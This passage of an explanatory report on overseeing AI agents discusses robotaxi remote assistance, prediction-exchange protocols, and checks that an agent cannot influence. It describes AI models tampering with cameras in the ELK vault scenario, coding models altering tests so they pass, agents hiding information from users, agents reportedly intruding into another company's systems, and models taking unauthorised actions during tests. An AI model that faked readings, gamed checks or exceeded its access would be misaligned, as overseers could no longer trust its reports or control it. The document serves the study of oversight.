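If the worker saw only what the car's cameras sent, the worker's view was redundant, and asking could help only if a person interpreted the images better than the car did. The question was also about something visible at the scene, which a person in Michigan was unlikely to know about independently. A remote worker could contribute more if, for example, the school district had sent the company a list of that morning's stops.

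The request was itself evidence that the signals were on, as in the warehouse. Suppose 80 per cent of such questions concern buses with active signals, and a worker receives a blurry image of a kind twice as common when the signals are off. The probability that the signals are on is still 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or 67 per cent. A worker who judged by the image alone would lean towards "No". A wrong "No" can put a child at risk, while a wrong "Yes" causes a short wait, so it would make sense to require much stronger evidence for "No".

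One incident can't show how often remote workers give wrong answers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports Waymo's statement that there had been no collisions in these events and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Waymo had already updated its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the violations had occurred after that update. Neither report gives the number of violations that involved a remote worker.

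### Trading predictions

The car and the worker exchanged one question and one word. Two parties can learn much more from each other if each states a probability and then revises it after hearing the other's.

In the hospital case, an agent that finds no drug interaction puts the chance that the drug is safe at 90 per cent, because the patient might still have a rash. If it had found an interaction, it would have said 0 per cent. A nurse who knows this can infer from "90 per cent" that there is no interaction. She then answers "100 per cent" if she sees no rash and "0 per cent" if she sees one. They have pooled their information without either mentioning a rash or an interaction.

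Economists and computer scientists have studied such exchanges since 1976, when Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly disagree about a probability. Later work showed that they can reach agreement by trading estimates. But real people and AI models don't share a complete and correct set of starting beliefs. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a weaker one that an ordinary machine-learning model can meet.

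Their example is a doctor who can feel how a patient reacts to touch and a model trained on far more patients than she has seen. The model gives a prediction, the doctor replies with hers, and they continue until the two are close. Afterwards, both learn the outcome. The condition on each party is *conversation calibration*. If $p$ is a party's current prediction, $p'$ is the other party's previous one and $y$ is the outcome, then in each round

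$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p = v,\; p' = v'\,] = v.$$

For example, of the cases where the model estimated 30 per cent and the doctor replied 50 per cent, half should turn out positive. She doesn't have to reason perfectly about the whole conversation.

If both parties meet this condition, then in all but a share $\delta$ of cases they come within $\varepsilon$ of each other after at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

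1. When a calibrated party replies $v$ to a prediction of $v'$, the average squared error falls by $(v-v')^2$.
2. If they still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in a share $\delta$ of cases, the round reduces the average error over all cases by at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$.
3. The average squared error of a probability is at most 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be no more than $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ such rounds.

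Disagreement is therefore useful, because each round of it makes the predictions more accurate. The parties are guaranteed to agree to within 10 percentage points in 90 per cent of cases after at most 1,000 rounds. That many rounds would be impractical for a doctor, but the limit is loose, and the hospital case needed only two messages. If the parties trade recommended actions instead of numbers, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the limit falls to $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$, or 100 rounds for the same settings.

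### When agreement leaves information unused

Two parties can agree and still be badly informed. In the earlier example with two random bits, the answer depends on whether the bits differ. Each party sees only one bit, so each puts the probability at 50 per cent. They agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although their two bits together determine the answer.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, work out when two parties can combine their information by exchanging predictions. Their condition compares a set of prediction rules that use both parties' inputs with a set for each party that uses only its own. Whenever some joint rule beats a constant guess, at least one party's own set must contain a rule that also beats it, even if only slightly. This has to hold for every distribution of cases, including the cases on which the parties have already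 agreed on a prediction. So if they agree on 50 per cent for some group of cases and a joint rule could still do better there, one of them can find an improvement alone and reopen the conversation.

The two bits violate this condition because neither bit alone beats a constant guess. Linear rules, which add up weighted inputs, satisfy the condition. With suitable learning methods and enough cases, the parties' final predictions are on average about as accurate as the best linear rule that sees all the inputs, even though neither party shares its inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover a joint rule outside the chosen set, so a fact that matters only in combination with another can still go unused.

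Even in simple cases, the agent and the person need to exchange estimates and revise them. Suppose an agent estimates a room's temperature from a thermometer that reads 5 degrees too high whenever a nearby radiator is on, which is half the time. A person in another room knows whether the radiator is on but has no idea what the temperature is. If the thermometer reads 24 degrees and all temperatures are about equally likely, the agent's best estimate is 21.5. The person's estimate is the same whether the radiator is on or off, so no formula for combining their first estimates can use what she knows. But if the agent tells her its estimate and the radiator is on, she can correct the estimate to 19.

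Routing and voting combine judgments that each party has already made, so they can't capture this kind of contribution. Collina and colleagues also cite a proof that any rule for combining fixed predictions must sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule always follows the same party. An exchange in which each party responds to the other avoids that limit.

After an exchange of predictions, the overseer still has to decide what to do with the result. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that agreed beliefs are hard to turn into a shortlist of answers that meets other requirements, such as not harming a person's own judgment. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) instead describes a method that lets users set rules for how a series of conversations should go, and enforces them by controlling which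 candidate answers the AI offers.

The condition on people is the hardest to meet. An algorithm can turn almost any predictive model into one that is approximately calibrated in conversation, but no similar method guarantees this for a doctor. If she counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did, she could repeat the mistake in every round of a longer conversation with an AI.

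A hospital could check for this before relying on such exchanges. It would record each prediction in order, group the cases by the AI's last prediction and the doctor's reply, and compare the reply in each group with how often the condition was present. The check needs outcomes for a fair sample of cases.

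## How can an overseer check an agent that can influence what is observed?

An agent that can move a camera, edit a log or choose which files to show affects what its overseer observes. Several readings can then be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three sensors watch a locked room and each independently misses an intruder 10 per cent of the time. All three then miss an intruder 0.1 per cent of the time. If their readings pass through one computer, and there is a 2 per cent chance that an agent has altered its reports to show an empty room, the chance that all three miss an intruder rises to about 2.1 per cent. Adding more sensors to that computer cannot bring it below 2 per cent. The agent is a common cause of the sensors' errors, which makes them correlated, as overseers' errors can also be.

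### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a harder version of this problem, in which the agent's plans are chosen for how they will look. Their toy scenario is a vault that protects a diamond. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions.
2. A planning program picks the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people.
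3. In some futures the diamond stays in the vault. In others it is gone, but someone has tampered with the cameras and the footage looks the same.
4. The program scores only the footage, so it has no reason to prefer the first kind of future.

The owner can add a microphone, a scale and more cameras. Each new sensor exposes some of the bad plans, because it lets the owner tell more futures apart. But the fourth step still applies to any remaining plan that loses the diamond and makes every reading look right.

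The rarity of such plans doesn't protect the overseer much. Suppose one plan in a million fakes every reading and produces good footage 99 per cent of the time, while the best honest plan manages 95 per cent because thieves sometimes get in. A program that searches all the plans for the one most likely to produce good footage will pick the fake. For the same reason, sensors that have seldom failed together in ordinary use may do so once an agent is optimising what they show.

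The argument proves that adding sensors is no guarantee, but not that a plan to fake every reading exists for a particular vault, or that a particular agent could find it. If faking the readings is harder than guarding the diamond, a program that takes effort into account will guard the diamond. The same sensors might therefore be adequate for one agent but not for a more capable one.

To predict the footage correctly, the model has to account for the tampering, so it contains information that the footage lacks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting the model to report this information. The obvious method is to train it on questions that people have answered, such as "Is the diamond still there?" But people can answer reliably only when the cameras are working. In those cases, a model that reports the facts gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the footage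 would believe. Their answers differ only when someone has tampered with the cameras, and people can't provide reliable training answers for those cases.

### Looking for an unusual cause

The Alignment Research Center's later proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, suggests finding the normal reason for a reading and checking whether it applies in a new case, without asking the model anything. Normally, the diamond looks the same from moment to moment because a stable object is reflecting light. If a thief swaps it for a replica, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The model's internal calculations might differ between these two cases even though the picture doesn't.

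One proposed test case is a simple grid world containing a diamond, two cameras that detect colour and a plate that measures weight. All three readings can look normal either because the diamond stayed in place or because other objects of the right colour and weight replaced it. The task is to distinguish these causes using the internals of a model that predicts the readings.

This is a research programme more than a working method. The Alignment Research Center says it does not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and finding explanations for large models may prove impossible. An unusual cause can also be innocent, such as the owner having the diamond cleaned, so an alarm would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of theft.

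Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's internals can contain information that its output conceals. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes of a model's activations usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But the researchers created these errors deliberately, with a simple trigger, and errors that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

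A similar problem, *measurement tampering*, arises in software. A coding model rewarded in training for passing tests may alter the tests so they pass, instead of completing the task. Researchers have built datasets that imitate such cases, hoping that detectors can use the model's own information about the tampering.

### Why an agent with the same goals might hide something

Training on people's ratings can reward an agent for hiding its failures. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent would ever hide anything from a person whose goals it fully shared. In their model, the agent and the person share one payoff, only the person knows her preferences, and each receives different observations. An action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have the same effects on the world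 but give her more information.

An agent that can influence what a person observes often does best by letting her see what happened. In one example, an agent tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. The best agent therefore switches logging on, even though this reveals its failures. More generally, an agent with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes if she responds as well as possible.

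Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why it might interfere in other circumstances.

*The agent has no other way to tell the user something.* A user asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. The agent knows which are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. Suppose there are four versions and one is compatible. If she chooses at random from the full list, she picks the compatible version a quarter of the time, but she always picks it if the agent removes the other three.

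*The agent needs to learn what a person prefers.* She is choosing between two computers that differ only in the make of processor, which matters little to her. Later, the agent will have to choose for her between a computer built for graphics chips and one built for ordinary processors, which matters a lot to her. If the agent makes the first choice look like the second, her answer will reveal the preference it needs to know. Suppose the small preference is worth 1 and the large one 10. The false display loses her 0.5 on average, because she no longer chooses by make of processor, but gains her 5, because the agent no longer has to guess later. Asking her would be better still, unless the burden of answering exceeds 0.5.

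A person who sometimes makes mistakes can do better with less information. For example, she might have to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary tells her which is better, and the full manual also tells her by how much. In the model, she picks the better setting with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in expected payoff. With the summary, $d$ is 4 and she earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, $d$ is 1 or 7 and she earns 3.86 on average, because she is careless when she knows that little is at stake. This result depends on how strongly payoffs influence her choices. If the influence were only 0.3 times as strong, she would earn more with the manual (3.41) than with the summary (3.07).

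#### What hiding costs

When an agent hides something to convey what it knows, it can also deprive the person of information she would otherwise have seen. Emmons and colleagues simulated this with five products, each worth the sum of two scores between 0 and 1. The person sees the first score of each product, and the agent sees none, some or all of the second scores. The agent can hide products before the person chooses.

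A version with two products is small enough to solve exactly. Suppose all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the agent sees both second scores, and the person always picks the visible product with the higher first score.

| What the agent does | Average worth of the product she picks |
|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 1.167 |
| Always hides the product with the lower second score | 1.167 |
| Hides that product only if its second score is lower by more than 1/3 | 1.216 |
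| Hides nothing and tells her the second scores | 1.233 |

If the agent always hides a product, it effectively makes the choice itself and her information goes unused. She does better if it hides one only when the second scores are far apart, and better still if it tells her the scores. In the five-product simulation, hiding products was purely harmful when the agent had no private information, and became more useful as that information increased.

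#### Telling benign from harmful omissions

An overseer may not be able to tell a benign omission from a harmful one. If an agent gives her a shortened list of CUDA versions, she can't see whether it removed the incompatible versions or the one she would have chosen. She can infer which versions are incompatible from the gaps in the list if she knows that the agent removes exactly those, but not if she is unsure of its goals.

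The best remedy is to let the agent and the person communicate. Emmons and colleagues prove that letting the agent tell the person everything it observes removes the first reason for interfering, and that two-way communication also removes the second. They caution that real communication takes time and that people may misunderstand it. Still, an agent that can write "I left out three incompatible versions" has little innocent reason to remove them silently. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. A button that restores the full list or a summary that links to the manual would do this.

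### When cross-checking can recover the truth

In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that learn from a reward signal that is wrong in some situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent finds out how good a situation is only by being in it. If being there also corrupts the signal, the agent has no other reading to reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues proved that no learning method can guarantee good results if there is no limit on how the signal can be wrong.

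The prospects improve if the agent can get information about one situation from several others. Suppose that at most $q$ sources are corrupt and all the rest are accurate. Then

$$2q+1$$

sources are enough, because at least $q+1$ of them report the truth and outvote the others. With at most two corrupt sources, for example, five are enough. With four, two corrupt sources that agree could tie with the two accurate ones. A single source that is known to be accurate would also be enough.

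The number $q$ has to include every sensor that a single cause can corrupt. If ten sensors send their readings through a computer that an agent can alter, $q$ is at least 10, and an overseer who relied on voting would need at least 21 sensors, with at least 11 of them connected some other way. In the vault, nobody can put a limit on $q$, so no number of sensors is enough.

### What makes a check independent

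An overseer who wants to check an agent needs a channel that meets three conditions.

*The agent can't influence the reading except by changing the fact itself.* Write $D$ for the fact in dispute, $X$ for what the agent does and $C$ for the reading. The condition is

$$C \perp X \mid D,$$

so once $D$ is settled, nothing else the agent does makes a difference to the reading. A camera in the vault fails this test even if nobody touches it, because a replica in front of it produces the same picture as the diamond.

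*The reading separates the states in dispute.* It has to have different probabilities when $D$ is true and when it is false.

*The reading was not a target of the agent's training.* Training an agent on a reading favours whatever makes the reading look good, which can make it a less reliable sign of the fact it is meant to measure. Developers can also turn a check into a target by accident. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5 per cent of faulty models. If developers try 20 faulty versions and release any that passes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will get through, assuming the errors are independent.

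Suppose an agent reports that it has backed up a company's accounts. The table applies the first two conditions to several possible checks.

| Check | Could it show success without a good backup? | Does it separate a good backup from a useless one? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Yes | Only if the report is accurate |
| A log that the agent can edit | Yes | Only if the log is accurate |
| A second AI model that reads this log | Yes, because the log can mislead it | Only if the log is accurate |
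| The storage company's record of the file's size | Yes, because a useless file can be the same size | Poorly |
| Restoring the file on a separate machine and comparing it with a protected copy of the accounts | No, if the agent can't control the machine or the copy | Yes |

The second AI model fails because of where it gets its information, however capable it is. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly argue that when one AI agent criticises another's work, a critic that sees the same misleading context as the agent is not an external verifier. They also warn that an agent may change the thing being evaluated or select favourable evidence. They recommend settling the goal, the environment that counts and the source of the measurements before the agent starts, if possible.

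One way to meet the third condition is to keep some sensors out of training and planning. The post *some hacky elk ideas* argues that this works best when developers hold back a whole type of data and faking it would take different work from faking the rest. Holding back one of ten similar cameras would add little, because whatever fools the other nine may well fool the tenth. Even a very different sensor is no guarantee, because a capable model may infer that it exists and predict what it will show.

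### Tests that could not reveal the fault

Even with full access to an agent's work and no tampering, an overseer can run a check that doesn't distinguish between the states in dispute. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a *silent defect* that those checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

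In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge gave the right answer, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have given $50 instead of zero. Both tests were relevant to the task, but only the second could reveal the fault.

The researchers followed 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects:

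| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects without going through these stages, so 43 of the 71 remained. In 34 of those 43, nobody had produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five, someone had produced it but the participant misread it, and in four the participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it. The paper's counts show that participants produced the one piece of evidence they needed in about half of all attempts, although its conclusion states that they never did.

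*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists similar conditions for catching errors: the error must be detectable, and the overseer must be able to identify it and have an effective way to intervene. In the coding study, most failures came before participants had anything to interpret. Suggesting which requirements remain untested might therefore help more than asking people to look more closely at results they already have.

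Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. In the second round, they were about as likely to run extra checks but more likely to recognise a defect.

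A visible failure may also have made people briefly more careful. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 out of 11, but that group had only six people. Success varied from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often programmers miss defects at work. Everyone could read all of the code, so they missed defects mostly because of limits in capability and effort rather than missing information.

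### When another organisation has the records

The AI company Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably caused it.

The organisation under attack can normally examine activity on its own machines, but not the agents' instructions or written reasoning. The developer can have both, but it needs a reason to search them or a monitor that does so continuously, and OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running during the attack. Neither kind of record is automatically reliable, because an intruder may be able to alter logs on the machines it enters. Copies that each organisation stores out of the agents' reach would be better evidence, especially if the two organisations can compare times and events quickly.

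The description of a test environment can be wrong too. Zhu and Cai cite an Anthropic report from August 2026 about models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests without the usual cyber safeguards. In some cases, an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. An overseer who reads only the agent's transcript and the test plan may believe the environment is sealed. A record of traffic leaving the test network, kept on equipment the agent can't reach, could show that the agent has access to outside systems.

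### Measuring the physical result

Robots and automated laboratories offer an advantage because overseers can often measure the same physical result in two different ways. Suppose a laboratory agent reports adding 5 millilitres of water to a flask. The pump's counter records how far its motor turned, so it may show 5 millilitres even if the tube is blocked. A scale under the flask should show about 5 grams more if the water arrived, and no change if it didn't. But if the pump and the scale both report through software that the agent controls, the second reading is much less useful. The scale therefore needs its own recorder. Someone also has to calibrate the scale against a known weight, since a badly calibrated sensor can report a plausible but wrong number.

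The scale's reading doesn't show whether the liquid is water. Zhu and Cai argue that checking whether an instrument works correctly and checking whether a scientific conclusion is correct require different evaluators. Their review also covers A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials. Weighing one of its products again would not settle whether it is a new material. In January 2026, A-Lab's researchers published a correction that revised their claims about how new the materials were and what the syntheses had produced.

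For physical systems, Zhu and Cai recommend testing first on recorded or simulated data, then on the hardware with harmless materials, conservative limits and independent measurement of what happened. Later trials should include deliberate faults, poor calibration and sensors that disagree, before the system runs unattended for longer. They also call for emergency stops that work independently of the AI model. If a stop button only sends the agent a request, the agent can still affect whether it stops. A switch that cuts power to the motors avoids this, if cutting the power is safe. A robot arm holding a heavy load, for example, also needs a brake that engages when the power goes off.
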